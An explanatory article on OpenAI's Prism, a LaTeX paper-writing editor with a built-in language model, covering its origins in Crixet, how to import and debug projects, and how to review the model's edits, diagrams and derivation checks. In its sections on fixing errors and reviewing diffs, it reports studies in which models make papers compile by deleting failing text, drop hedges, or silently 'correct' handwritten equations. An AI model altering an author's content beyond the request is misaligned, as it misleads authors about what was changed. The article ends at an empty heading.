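# OpenAI's Prism: writing scientific papers in LaTeX with a built-in AI model

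## What Prism is and where it came from

Prism is a free, browser-based workspace for writing scientific papers. Users write in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most papers in mathematics and physics, in an editor with a built-in OpenAI language model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Prism on January 27, 2026 and will close it on January 1, 2027. It will then delete users' data, according to *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026), a report on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. Anyone who wants to keep a paper has to export it before that date.

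An open project has the LaTeX source on the left of the screen and the finished page on the right, with a list of the project's files and, at the bottom, a box for requests to the model. On launch day, OpenAI staff demonstrated it on the Latent Space podcast (*Prism*, 2026). They opened a colleague's physics paper and asked the model to proofread the introduction. The model read the project's files and returned a diff, which showed the old wording in red and the proposed wording in green, and the staff accepted all the changes at once. ChatGPT could have given the same advice, but the author would have had to upload the files first and paste the answers back. OpenAI wanted to remove that copying. In its launch post, *Introducing Prism* (2026), the company complained that researchers lose context as they move between editors, PDFs, LaTeX compilers, reference managers and chat windows.

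Prism launched with GPT-5.2. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation*, a later update added GPT-5.3 and the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an AI program that edits files and runs commands in a project folder).

### LaTeX, and why people edit it in a browser

In a word processor the author sees the page more or less as it will print, and formats it by hand. In LaTeX the author types plain text with commands mixed in, and a program turns that source into a PDF. Running the program is called compiling. Here is the source of one equation:

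```
\begin{equation}
  x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}
\end{equation}
```

And here is what the reader of the PDF sees:

$$x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a} \tag{1}$$

Commands start with a backslash. `\frac` sets the two pieces in braces after it one above the other, `\sqrt` draws a root sign over the contents of its braces, `\pm` prints the plus-or-minus sign, and the caret raises the 2. The first and last lines put the equation on its own line and number it. If the author adds another equation further up, this one becomes number 2 at the next compile, and mentions of it in the text update too if they use its label. For citations, the author keeps the details of each work in a separate bibliography file and types a short key in the text, and LaTeX prints the reference in the journal's style.

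LaTeX suits people who write long documents full of formulas and cross-references, or who have to send a paper to a second journal after a rejection. Cambridge Mathematics points out that because the formatting is not in the text, material can move from one template to another and take on the new style when the author compiles it. The great majority of people in the mathematical sciences rely on LaTeX, but much of biology and medicine writes in Word, so Engadget's *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research* goes too far in saying that nearly the entire scientific community relies on it.

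The drawback of LaTeX is that writing in it is a kind of programming, with similar annoyances. A missing closing command can stop the whole document from compiling. Authors also draw diagrams by typing commands, usually with a package called TikZ, and the speakers on Latent Space complained about the hours spent in graduate school getting one diagram to line up.

LaTeX is free software, but it also comes in several distributions, and co-authors rarely have the same one. callegar (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, describes a typical group in *Fully Tagged PDF (even for math) is in the works for LaTeX*: one member runs MiKTeX on Windows, another runs TeX Live on Linux, and a third uses whatever packages a Linux distribution supplies. A cloud editor gives such a group one reference installation on the provider's servers, which everyone uses through a browser. If the paper compiles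 there but fails on one person's laptop, the problem is probably in the laptop's setup.

Cloud editors also let several people edit the same document at once. Overleaf is the most widely used, and even people who dislike it tend to admit that it does this well. In *Anyone experienced crixet.com?*, Mueller (2025) asked an online group of LaTeX users about alternatives to Overleaf. Peter Flynn, who has written an introduction to LaTeX, replied that he had only ever used LaTeX on his own devices and could not stand systems that tried to tell him what to do. He still called Overleaf's collaborative mode excellent and thought nobody could reliably match it with their own installation. The drawback is that an outage can stop people from working, and Mueller had asked his question because this happened to him when Overleaf went down.

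### Crixet

The alternative Mueller had found was Crixet, which later became Prism. At the time, it was in a test phase and admitting users gradually.

Victor Powell started Prism. He told Latent Space that he left Meta about three years before Prism's launch, so around the start of 2023, and looked at various projects. He settled on this one because people understood it as soon as he showed it to them, and he built it for about a year and a half. He said it was almost embarrassing how little work he put into anything besides the product.

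Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science group, was looking for a way into scientific writing. He thought the existing tools had changed little since he wrote papers in graduate school. He came across Crixet in a Reddit post but had trouble finding out who was behind it, and assumed the company was being secretive on purpose. He eventually found Powell on Twitter and sent him a message with his phone number. They spoke by phone and then by video, met in San Francisco, and OpenAI bought the company.

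OpenAI has not made the terms of the acquisition public. Engadget reported that OpenAI announced the deal on the day it launched Prism, and the launch post doesn't include a price or a date for the deal. Weil described the acquisition as part of the science group's search for products, and he announced that group on September 2, 2025. If he began looking only then, the first message, the purchase and the conversion of Crixet into Prism all took place in under five months. That would be quick, but it is more plausible because so much of the product already existed.

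Mueller got access overnight and told the group that Crixet supported the Vim keyboard commands he had been using to write on his own machine. Comments and joint editing seemed to him a lot smoother than on Overleaf. The service was free, though he wondered for how long. These were first impressions after less than a day, but a Hacker News user, vitalnodo, also compared Crixet favorably with Overleaf when Prism came out. Vitalnodo recalled that Crixet compiled more complex documents than Overleaf allowed and let people share projects more freely, even without registering. Crixet had at first compiled papers in the user's browser, vitalnodo said, and later moved that work to servers.

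Crixet already had an AI assistant. Engadget reported that it was called Chirp and that OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version of its model that reasons at length before it answers. heise online's *Prism* therefore gives OpenAI slightly too much credit when it describes a renamed LaTeX editor with AI functions added. OpenAI's main contribution was a much stronger model. In its launch post, OpenAI credits Crixet with "a strong base of a mature writing and collaboration environment" and says users can now use the new model to revise text with the whole paper as context, search for related literature, turn a photograph of a whiteboard into LaTeX, and make simple edits by voice. OpenAI did not say which of these Chirp could already do.

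A few things got worse for existing users. OpenAI stopped offering Crixet as a separate product and required everyone who edits a project to have an account. Mueller had been able to switch the AI off completely in Crixet, but vitalnodo understood that Prism would not allow this. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Prism, a Free LaTeX-Native Workspace with Integrated GPT-5.2* calls the AI features optional. Both can be right, because an author can write a whole paper in Prism without using the model, even though its input box stays on the screen.

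### The terms at launch

Prism was free for anyone with a personal ChatGPT account, with no limits on projects, collaborators or compile time. Unlimited compile time matters because a long paper with many figures can take minutes to compile, and free services often stop the process before it finishes. OpenAI said it would offer more powerful AI features "through paid ChatGPT plans over time".

These terms were generous by the standards of the field. In HKUST Library's *Prism*, a guide from February 2026, an engineering librarian at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology told students and staff that Overleaf's free tier allowed only one collaborator per project and limited daily use of its AI features. The university has no Overleaf subscription. Prism had neither limit, though users in Hong Kong needed a VPN to reach it. One researcher quoted by InfoQ thought the AI was the least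 useful part of Prism, and preferred Prism to Overleaf simply because projects and collaborators were free.

The offer covered personal accounts only. In January, OpenAI wrote that organisations on the ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Education plans would get Prism "soon". In spring 2026, it was still promising them access "in the near future" on its help page, *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*. That page also has a restriction that the launch post lacked. People on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could use Prism only if they had never belonged to a Business or Enterprise workspace.

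The wider access apparently never came. OpenAI confirmed in April that it was winding Prism down, which left little reason to open it to new groups of customers. A later OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT Business*, lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex as part of a Business seat and doesn't mention Prism. The omission is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the wind-down.

This was an odd gap for a product aimed at scientists, since universities and companies buy the plans it left out. TechInformed noted at the launch that OpenAI had not described any of the controls corporate research departments look for, such as logs of user activity, settings for how long the provider keeps data, or a way for administrators to enforce rules. Researchers still signed up for Prism individually.

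### OpenAI for Science

Prism came out of OpenAI for Science, a group led by Weil, who had been OpenAI's chief product officer. Weil (2025) announced the group in a thread on X. Its goal was to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform that speeds up discovery. He planned to hire a small team of academics who were outstanding in their fields, firm believers in AI and good at explaining science, and to pair them with OpenAI's researchers. The ambition was to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", according to an announcement for OpenAI's *Hybrid Event*, a talk with Weil among the speakers.

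The examples in Weil's thread were all research results. GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in a paper on convex optimisation after 17 minutes of reasoning, and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had checked the proof. A custom model had designed better variants of proteins used in stem-cell research. An immunologist had uploaded measurements of nearly 1,300 metabolites from patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, and said that GPT-5 recovered in minutes almost everything his team had found in a month. The black-hole physicist Alex Lupsasca, one of the group's first recruits, joined after GPT-5 Pro solved in minutes problems that usually take people days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery*.

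A LaTeX editor is a modest product for a group with such aims, and OpenAI called Prism "an early step". Weil said on Latent Space that good models are only half of the job, and that the other half is putting them inside the tools people already use, as had happened in software engineering the year before. Prism was supposed to give scientists more time for science by reducing the time they spend typing up papers. That is a reasonable case for building it, but faster typesetting shortens the last stage of a project and does not speed up the experiments, which limits what Prism could do for the larger goal.

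According to Storyboard18, OpenAI said at the launch that it had not designed Prism to conduct research independently and that the tool needs human guidance. TechInformed likewise described Prism as a workflow product rather than autonomous science.

The line is less sharp than that suggests, because the model in the editor can do much more than correct punctuation. The podcast demonstration used one of Lupsasca's physics papers, on black holes. While the model worked on a diagram for it, the staff opened a second chat and asked whether a certain operator was a symmetry of the wave equation in the paper. The model worked through the mathematics and answered that it was. In a third chat, it wrote six pages of lecture notes on curvature. Checking a symmetry is research in the ordinary sense of the word, but Lupsasca had already chosen the problem and written the paper, and the model checked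 the symmetry only because the staff asked it to.

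## Importing a project, editing text and fixing compile errors

HKUST Library expects most people who open Prism to have a paper under way, and its guide explains how to move one from Overleaf. The download icon beside a project in Overleaf's list saves the whole project as a .zip file. Prism's Import menu accepts that file or an ordinary folder, and users can also drag either onto the All Projects page. Prism then creates a project from the files and opens it. If the import hangs, OpenAI recommends trying again and, if that fails, sending the .zip to its support staff.

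A long paper often consists of several .tex files, and the compiler has to start from the main one. This file contains the `\documentclass` command, which sets the type of document, and it loads the others. An author can find it by searching the project for that command. The search may find two files, because one project can hold two documents, such as a paper and its supplement. Overleaf's editor will compile any file that contains the command, according to *Can I choose which file is the main tex file*.

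Overleaf stores the choice of main file, compiler and version of TeX Live, a collection of LaTeX software released yearly, in the project's settings. All three are worth writing down before the move, because they are not part of the paper's text. Overleaf's default compiler is pdfLaTeX, and a paper written for XeLaTeX or LuaLaTeX may fail under it. A new edition of TeX Live can also stop an old paper from compiling.

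The author then compiles the project or turns on automatic compiling. If compilation succeeds, the PDF appears in the right pane. If it fails, that pane shows the log, which records the compiler's steps and any problems.

Some errors are normal after an import. The librarian's own paper arrived from Overleaf with figures missing. A common cause is the image path, which Prism reads from the folder of the .tex file that includes the image, while most LaTeX setups start from the main file's folder. If `results.tex` is in a subfolder and `plot.png` is in the project's top folder, the path in Prism must be `../plot.png`, where the two dots mean "one folder up". The author may have to change the path back to compile the paper outside Prism.

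### What the assistant has access to

At the launch, Victor Powell told Latent Space that Prism automatically puts all of a project's files into the model's context, the text the model can use when it answers. An author who pastes one paragraph into ChatGPT gives the model only that paragraph.

The difference matters in LaTeX because a sentence in the source often depends on other files. If the author has defined `\Hp` at the top of the main file as shorthand for an operator, a model given only the paragraph has to guess what `\Hp` means, and may replace it or use another command that the paper never defines. The same problem arises with equation labels and bibliography keys.

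Giving the model the whole paper can also matter for the argument. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models single paragraphs from published computer science papers and asked for revisions. One paragraph stated that summaries from the journal eLife simplify more. Readability scores elsewhere in the paper supported this, but GPT-6-astra, which saw only the paragraph, replaced the claim with a statement that the evidence did not establish it. With the whole paper, the model would have had access to the scores, but the experiment didn't test whether it would then have kept the claim.

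The model may not use the files well even when it has them. If an author corrects a sample size from 400 to 40 in the methods, a phrase like "our large sample" in the discussion has to change as well. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether AI editors update such dependent claims after a fact changes elsewhere in a scientific manuscript. On the hardest cases, where the dependent claim is implicit or freely worded, five systems scored from 0.148 to 0.705. Prism was not among the products it named, but an author should search for dependent claims after any factual edit, whatever the tool.

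### Making an edit

The model shows its edits as a red and green diff. The author chooses Keep or Undo for each change, then compiles again to update the PDF.

In the launch demonstration, Powell asked the model to proofread the introduction of his colleague's paper paragraph by paragraph and to suggest places where he could simplify. Simplifying goes beyond correcting mistakes because it removes words, and in a physics paper some of those words may be conditions on a result. Powell kept all the changes without reading them. The host said he hoped it was all true, and Powell joked that changing someone else's paper was no big deal.

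The joke in the live demo showed how easily an author can skip the one check in the process, though it isn't a fair basis for judging the product. HKUST Library tells its readers that they stay in control because Prism asks for confirmation before it applies a change, but this is true only if they read the change.

Short requests are easier to check and seem to work more reliably. In *Prism is full of bugs and inconsistencies*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, maasir complained that requests for major changes often produced no diff. The reply was to make smaller edits and compile often. This is good advice anyway, because if the paper stops compiling after one small edit, the author knows where to look.

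Prism can run several chats at once, so the author can keep working during a slow request. Powell asked one chat to check a calculation and show the answer in the chat without changing the paper, and he had another write lecture notes in a separate file. Both instructions are worth copying, because two chats that edit the same paragraph could each propose a change to wording the other has already replaced.

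Prism also accepts spoken requests. Powell typed a long instruction about where to place a diagram, then agreed, when the host asked, that he should have used the voice button. OpenAI recommends voice for simple changes. A request to turn a paragraph into a bulleted list is easier to say aloud than an equation.

### Finding and fixing errors

Red and yellow markers in the editor's margin show problems Prism has detected. The author can click a marker to see details and ask the assistant for a fix. The assistant explains the error and proposes an edit, which the author keeps and then checks by compiling again. A "Fix with AI" button beside the alerts in the Tools menu starts the same process. For HKUST Library, this restored missing figures within seconds.

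Some messages need no action. For example, an "overfull \hbox" warning means that LaTeX could not fit a line neatly into its space, and the author can ignore it if the page looks fine.

When there are many errors, OpenAI advises authors to start with the first one in the log, because the later ones are often its consequences. Here is a small document with one mistake (the numbers on the left are line numbers):

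```
 1  \documentclass{article}
 2  \begin{document}
 3  \begin{quote}
 4  We took two steps:
 5  \begin{itemize}
 6    \item We cleaned the data.
 7    \item We fitted the model.
 8  \end{quote}
 9  The fit was good.
10  \end{document}
```

The author wanted an indented passage (`quote`) with a bulleted list (`itemize`) inside it, and forgot to write `\end{itemize}` after line 7. The log has two errors:

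```
! LaTeX Error: \begin{itemize} on input line 5 ended by \end{quote}.
! LaTeX Error: \begin{quote} on input line 3 ended by \end{document}.
```

LaTeX pairs each `\end` with the most recent `\begin` that is still open. It therefore pairs the `\end{quote}` on line 8 with the list's `\begin{itemize}`, reports a mismatch and closes the list. The indented passage stays open until the end of the document, which causes a second error even though the author closed the passage correctly. Adding `\end{itemize}` after line 7 removes both errors.

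An author who started with the second error would probably add another `\end{quote}` just before line 10. The second message would disappear, but the first would remain, and "The fit was good" would print as part of the indented passage. In a real paper, with environments nested three or four deep, one missing line can fill the screen with errors.

The first error is the best place to look, but its wording can still mislead. *TeXFix-Bench* (Venkateshmurthy, 2026) collects 168 faults that stop a LaTeX document from compiling, most of them from a question-and-answer site. The largest group, at 18.5%, was "undefined control sequence", the error LaTeX gives for a command that hasn't been defined. The author may have misspelled the command or forgotten to load the package that defines it. The two people who sorted the faults sometimes disagreed about whether to label the symptom or the cause.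 In Beamer, the LaTeX class for slides, a program listing can produce an error about an extra brace even when all the braces are correct. Marking the slide as `[fragile]` fixes this.

If the error message doesn't help, the author can comment out half of the text and compile again. LaTeX skips any line that starts with a percent sign. If the error goes away, it was in that half; otherwise it is in the other. The author then repeats this on the half with the error. Ten rounds are enough to find one line in a thousand, but each cut has to keep every `\begin` together with its `\end`. The same method finds a figure or table that makes compiling very slow.

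The result is a minimal example, a document of a few lines that still fails to compile, which is also the best thing to show the assistant or a colleague. A minimal example is also a good way to test a package. Prism supports many common packages, but OpenAI warns that rare, outdated or unmaintained ones may fail. If a document that only loads the package doesn't compile, the paper's text isn't causing the error, and the author needs a different package.

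An error sometimes persists after you correct the source. LaTeX writes auxiliary files, for example to store the table of contents, and an old one can cause the same error in the next compile. Reloading the page in Prism forces a clean build.

A model can make a document compile by deleting the part that fails, so an author should read the assistant's repairs as carefully as its edits to the prose. In Venkateshmurthy's tests, 13.6% to 18.5% of the repairs that compiled, depending on the model, had materially altered the document's text. He did not test Prism, and his models were not given the error message, which Prism's assistant can use.

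### When a grammar fix changes the meaning

Compile errors are easy to notice. A change of meaning is much harder to spot, because the paper compiles and the new sentence reads well. Here is an invented example, with a minus sign for the old text and a plus sign for the new:

```
- The drug appear to reduce relapse in most of the patients we followed.
+ The drug reduces relapse in patients.
```

The only mistake in the original is "appear", which should be "appears". The edit deletes the word instead of correcting it. It also drops "most" and "we followed", which turns a cautious report about one group of patients into a general claim about a drug.

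*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Abdulhai, White and colleagues, reports a nearly 70 percent increase in neutral essay answers. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track, credited the finding to a team from Princeton and UC San Diego but mistakenly said the increase came from grammar-only edits by language models.

It comes from an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no AI, and 55 could use a chatbot as they liked. Of those 55, 28 had it write little or nothing, and the rest used it heavily to generate text. A language model classified the essays as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without AI. Those 55 people chose how much to use the chatbot, so part of the gap may be because people with no strong opinion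 were more willing to let it write for them.

In a separate test of grammar edits, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. They converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each revision moved it. When the models got only the essay and an instruction to revise it for grammar, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013. When they also got an expert's comments on the draft, it was 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that followed them was no longer only correcting grammar. The study also reports large shifts for "minimal" edits, but the prompt for those was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which most people wouldn't consider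 a minimal edit.

The study is therefore good evidence that models change what people write when the models do much of the writing, but weaker evidence about the effect of a plain grammar check. It also used opinion essays, which differ a lot from scientific papers.

Liao and colleagues tested something closer to Prism's use. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 papers and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, the one Prism launched with. When they asked only for polishing, no model added doubts that the source didn't support. In a comparison of six models, polishing weakened or narrowed 3–11% of the original claims, while most of the requests that mentioned peer review weakened or narrowed 14–33%. Asking for scientific accuracy also made the models they tried it on more defensive. Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked 48 of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers and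 agreed that 28 were warranted and 10 were unnecessary.

Models can also err in the other direction. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-5.2 was asked to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 15 revisions drifted from the original, mostly because the model removed a total of 55 hedges. The 100% rate overstates the problem, because the test used only three made-up paragraphs and counted a revision as drifting if it lost a single hedge. But *SciZoom* (2026) found a similar shift in published machine-learning abstracts, where words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "prove" held steady. Authors may have changed their habits for other reasons too.

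Taken together, these results suggest that the wording of the request matters a great deal. "Compelling" invites stronger claims and "reviewers" invites weaker ones. An author who wants neither could write something like this:

> Correct spelling, grammar and punctuation in the introduction. Do not change any claim, hedge, number or citation. If a sentence seems wrong, list it in the chat and leave the text alone.

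The last sentence lets the model criticize the paper without rewriting it. Instructions like this help, but the model's edits still need checking. In the *Paper Pilot* test, stricter rules cut drifting revisions from 15 to 9.

### Reviewing a diff

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) defines a presentation-only edit as one that leaves the strength and scope of the claims unchanged, along with the numbers, citations and evidence. Such an edit doesn't add, remove or change any hedge or intensifier, or present an aim as an achievement. An edit that fails this test may still be an improvement, but the author has to approve it as a change to the science.

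The easiest way to apply the definition is to read the red text before the green, because the green text usually sounds fine on its own, even if a word like "most" has been dropped. In the red text, the author looks for words that limit a claim ("may", "some", "roughly", "in mice") and checks that each has a counterpart in the green. The author also checks the verbs, since "is associated with" and "causes" describe different findings, as well as minus signs, units and every `\cite`.

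If a diff replaces a whole paragraph to fix two commas, it is better to undo it and ask for a smaller edit, because the extra rewording can hide a change in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four AI models whether the meaning had stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the planted change was the only one, and 60 of 77 when the rest of the passage was also reworded. In one case its answer mentioned that "often" had become "always" but called the change minor and approved it. Human readers may do better, but they also get tired, and a long diff gives them more to compare.

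So a second chat may miss harmful edits if it is asked only whether the first one's edits are safe. Kaliutau got much better results by adding a short checklist that told the models to check every qualification, negation, frequency word and causal claim. Three of the four models then approved at most one altered passage each, but Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. A second chat with such a checklist is a reasonable first pass over a long paper, but the author should still read the abstract and conclusions line by line, because those are the parts most people will quote.

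## Equations, diagrams and running code

An author can judge an edit to a sentence by reading the diff. This is much harder with a diagram, because few people can picture it from its source, a list of coordinates and drawing commands. The author has to compile the paper and compare the PDF with the original drawing.

### Turning a whiteboard drawing into TikZ

In the launch demonstration, Victor Powell uploaded a photo of a commutative diagram he had drawn on a whiteboard. In such a diagram, letters stand for mathematical objects and arrows for the maps between them, and every route from one object to another gives the same result. Powell asked the model to turn the photo into TikZ, put the diagram at the top of the introduction and get the details right.

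After compiling, he said the model had nailed it. The Latent Space host told him to check the details and then began to say where the C vertex should be, but the conversation moved on to voice input.

A vertex that is slightly out of line is easy to see and doesn't change the mathematics. A reversed arrow does. Here is an invented example with both mistakes. Suppose the whiteboard showed a square with C directly below A, and an arrow *k* from C to D:

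```
 1  \begin{tikzpicture}
 2    \node (A) at (0,2)   {$A$};
 3    \node (B) at (3,2)   {$B$};
 4    \node (C) at (0.6,0) {$C$};
 5    \node (D) at (3,0)   {$D$};
 6    \draw[->] (A) -- node[above] {$f$} (B);
 7    \draw[->] (A) -- node[left]  {$g$} (C);
 8    \draw[->] (B) -- node[right] {$h$} (D);
 9    \draw[->] (D) -- node[below] {$k$} (C);
10  \end{tikzpicture}
```

Line 4 puts C 0.6 cm too far to the right, and writing `(0,0)` fixes it. Line 9 draws *k* from D to C instead of from C to D. The whiteboard diagram meant that going from A to D through B gives the same result as going through C. The one in the paper means that going from A to C directly gives the same result as going through B and D, a different claim that may be false. Both versions compile without a warning.

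It helps to check the positions of the diagram's parts in the PDF and the arrows in the source. Each arrow has its own `\draw` line with a start, a label and an end, so the author can compare the arrows one by one with the whiteboard.

### How well models draw

During the demonstration, the host asked whether there was a benchmark for this kind of task, and Powell said they needed one. A few already existed, but Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a larger one in *Diagram-MMU* and gave Prism's diagram feature as a reason. They collected 3,744 diagrams from TikZ manuals and online communities and used 12 models to generate code from the pictures. They then compiled the code and compared the elements of each resulting drawing with those of the original.

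GPT-5.2, the model Prism launched with, scored between 62 and 71 out of 100 on element types, text and colors, but only 8.0 on position. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same scores, with 9.2 on position.

The position score is stricter than it looks. An element counts as correctly placed only if the overlap between its box and the correct box is at least 30% of the total area the two boxes cover. A label of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by a little more than half its width, which a reader might not notice. GPT-5.2's drawings also had the highest overall visual similarity to the originals among the six closed models. An author can therefore expect most of the right elements, often slightly out of place, like the C vertex in the demonstration. Three-dimensional shapes were the hardest for all the models, followed by charts in the tasks that involved writing code.

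If the first drawing is poor, it is worth asking for another. Across the models, the second attempt brought the largest improvement, and attempts after the fourth added little. GPT-5.2 also copied diagrams somewhat better when Bo and colleagues gave it a list of the objects in the picture. They drew their lists from the original code, so an author's own list would be cruder, but a description such as "four vertices, with C directly below A" takes only a few seconds to type.

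Changing an existing figure is a different task, because the model has to make the requested change and leave the rest alone. *Edit2TikZ* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,548 such edits. The models were given a picture of a figure and an instruction, and had to write TikZ code for the edited version. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the results, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people on a sample of 100. A grade of 80 means the edit is essentially done, and 100 means it is perfect.

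| Model | Figures that compiled | Edit score, all figures | Edit score, compiled figures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.4% | 75.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 65.0 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7% | 64.1 | 84.7 |

Zhang and colleagues gave a zero to every figure that didn't compile. The last column divides each score by the share of figures that compiled, which removes those zeros and most of the gap between the models. The figures that failed were probably harder than average, so they might still score lower than the others if they were fixed. Still, much of the problem is code that doesn't compile, and an assistant can detect that and try again.

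Deleting an element or changing a label was the easiest kind of edit, while moving elements and replacing one shape with another were among the hardest.

Working from an image was also a large part of the problem. When Qwen3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model, had to reconstruct the source from the image before editing it, 65% of the figures compiled and the edit score was 47. When it was given the original source, 91% compiled and the score was 74. An author who has a figure's TikZ code should therefore put it in the project and ask for a change to the code, using a screenshot only if the code is unavailable.

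Models can also draw from a text description alone. For *Math-Vision Diagrams*, Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues (2026) used AI models to describe 2,920 diagrams from mathematics competitions, then gave the descriptions to 11 models to draw from. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most balanced results. GPT-5.4 did much worse. When the researchers looked at its drawings, they found that it often wrote overly complicated TikZ with miscalculated coordinates, which compiled but produced incorrect diagrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro's diagrams were the most precise by two measures, but only 70.7% of them compiled. The same model had the best compile rate in the editing test, so a compile rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to another task.

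Training a model specifically for TikZ has had mixed results. TikZero+, with 10 billion parameters, came last in the test by Bo and colleagues. In *Scientific Graphics Program Synthesis via Dual Self-Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller model by compiling its code and rewarding it when the picture resembled the original. Their model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on their own set of 611 figures.

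### Handwritten equations

Prism can also turn a photo of handwritten equations into LaTeX. The main danger is that the model will correct the equations instead of transcribing them as written.

Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, tested 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwriting, many of them from students' mathematics answer sheets. Accuracy fell sharply on complicated multi-line formulas. Several models also corrected the writers' mistakes, although the task was to copy them. To make the test hard, Guo and colleagues filtered the images taken from public collections, removing those that one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, could read easily. Error rates for ordinary handwriting should therefore be lower.

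The model can "correct" something the author intended. In relativity, for example, some physicists write $ds^2 = dt^2 - dx^2$ and others write $ds^2 = -dt^2 + dx^2$. Either works if the paper uses it throughout. If the model changes the signs in one equation to the version more common in its training data, that equation becomes inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It is safer to convert a long derivation a few lines at a time and compare each part with the original.

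Fewer tests cover LaTeX without pictures. *TeXpert* (2025) tested how well models write LaTeX from text instructions, but its models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now badly out of date. In *tmu*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three other models the harder job of merging a file of theorems with a file of proofs that defined some of the same commands differently. Authors run into this problem when they paste in a section from a co-author's paper. All four models did better when the files were in .tmu, a format that the paper promotes as an alternative to LaTeX for work with AI. After a merge, searching the PDF for "??" helps find broken cross-references, because LaTeX prints it when it can't find a reference's target.

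### Checking a derivation

In a separate chat, Powell had the model check an operator called H+, and he accepted the model's answer that H+ was a symmetry of the black-hole paper's wave equation.

An operator turns one function into another, for example by differentiating it. It is a symmetry of an equation if it turns every solution into another solution. The black-hole equation is long, but the same kind of check works on Laplace's equation, which waves in flat space obey when they don't change over time. In two dimensions, it is

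$$L\psi = \frac{\partial^2 \psi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \psi}{\partial y^2} = 0$$

Rotating a solution gives another solution, and the operator for a small rotation is

$$R\psi = x\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial y} - y\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x}$$

We can check that *R* is a symmetry by applying *L* to *Rψ*. The product rule produces two extra terms, $2\,\partial^2\psi/\partial x\,\partial y$ from the first half of *R* and the same term with a minus sign from the second half. They cancel, so $L(R\psi) = R(L\psi)$. If *ψ* is a solution, then $L\psi = 0$, so $L(R\psi) = 0$ and *Rψ* is also a solution.

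Now suppose the paper has a typo, with a plus sign where *R* has a minus. Call this operator *S*. The extra terms now add up instead of canceling:

$$L(S\psi) = S(L\psi) + 4\,\frac{\partial^2 \psi}{\partial x\,\partial y}$$

The last term is usually not zero, so *S* is not a symmetry.

A correct calculation of this kind settles the question for the equation and operator as written, but it doesn't show that the equation describes the physics properly or that the symmetry is new. It also leaves out boundary conditions, and near a black hole an operator might turn a solution that behaves well at the horizon into one that doesn't. Powell asked only about the stationary, axisymmetric case, in which nothing changes over time or as you go around the axis, so the answer doesn't cover other solutions.

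The check can also fail when the algebra is correct. If a paper about rotations has *S* where it should have *R*, the model may read it as *R*, check *R* and report no errors, even though the paper is still wrong. A proof in the chat can also skip the crucial step with a phrase like "a direct calculation shows".

The request can make this more likely. Powell asked the model to verify that H+ was "indeed" a symmetry, which gave away the answer he expected. A more neutral version would be:

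> Copy the definition of the operator exactly as it appears in the source. Apply the wave operator to it, show every term, and tell me what is left over. Do not assume the result is zero.

The quickest independent check is to try a special case. The function $x^2 - y^2$ solves Laplace's equation, and *S* turns it into zero, which is also a solution, so *S* passes. But *xy* is a solution too, and *S* turns it into $x^2 + y^2$, which isn't, because *L* gives 4 instead of 0. One failure disproves the claim, but a false claim can pass any number of tests by chance. Simple, symmetrical test functions are especially likely to give a misleading pass because terms tend to vanish.

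A computer algebra system can do the general calculation. This is the check in SymPy, a free Python library:

```python
from sympy import symbols, Function, diff, expand

x, y = symbols('x y')
psi = Function('psi')(x, y)

def L(f): return diff(f, x, 2) + diff(f, y, 2)
def S(f): return x*diff(f, y) + y*diff(f, x)

print(expand(L(S(psi)) - S(L(psi))))
```

The script prints `4*Derivative(psi(x, y), x, y)`, the leftover term from above. With a minus sign in the definition of *S*, it prints 0. The model can write such a script, but the author should compare its definitions with those in the compiled paper, because the script would repeat any silent correction.

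For a long proof with many cases, the strongest check is a formal proof in a language such as Lean. The author writes the theorem and its proof in code, and a program checks every step. This rules out gaps in the argument, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. For a single identity like this one, computer algebra is usually enough and takes far less work.

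### Running code with Codex

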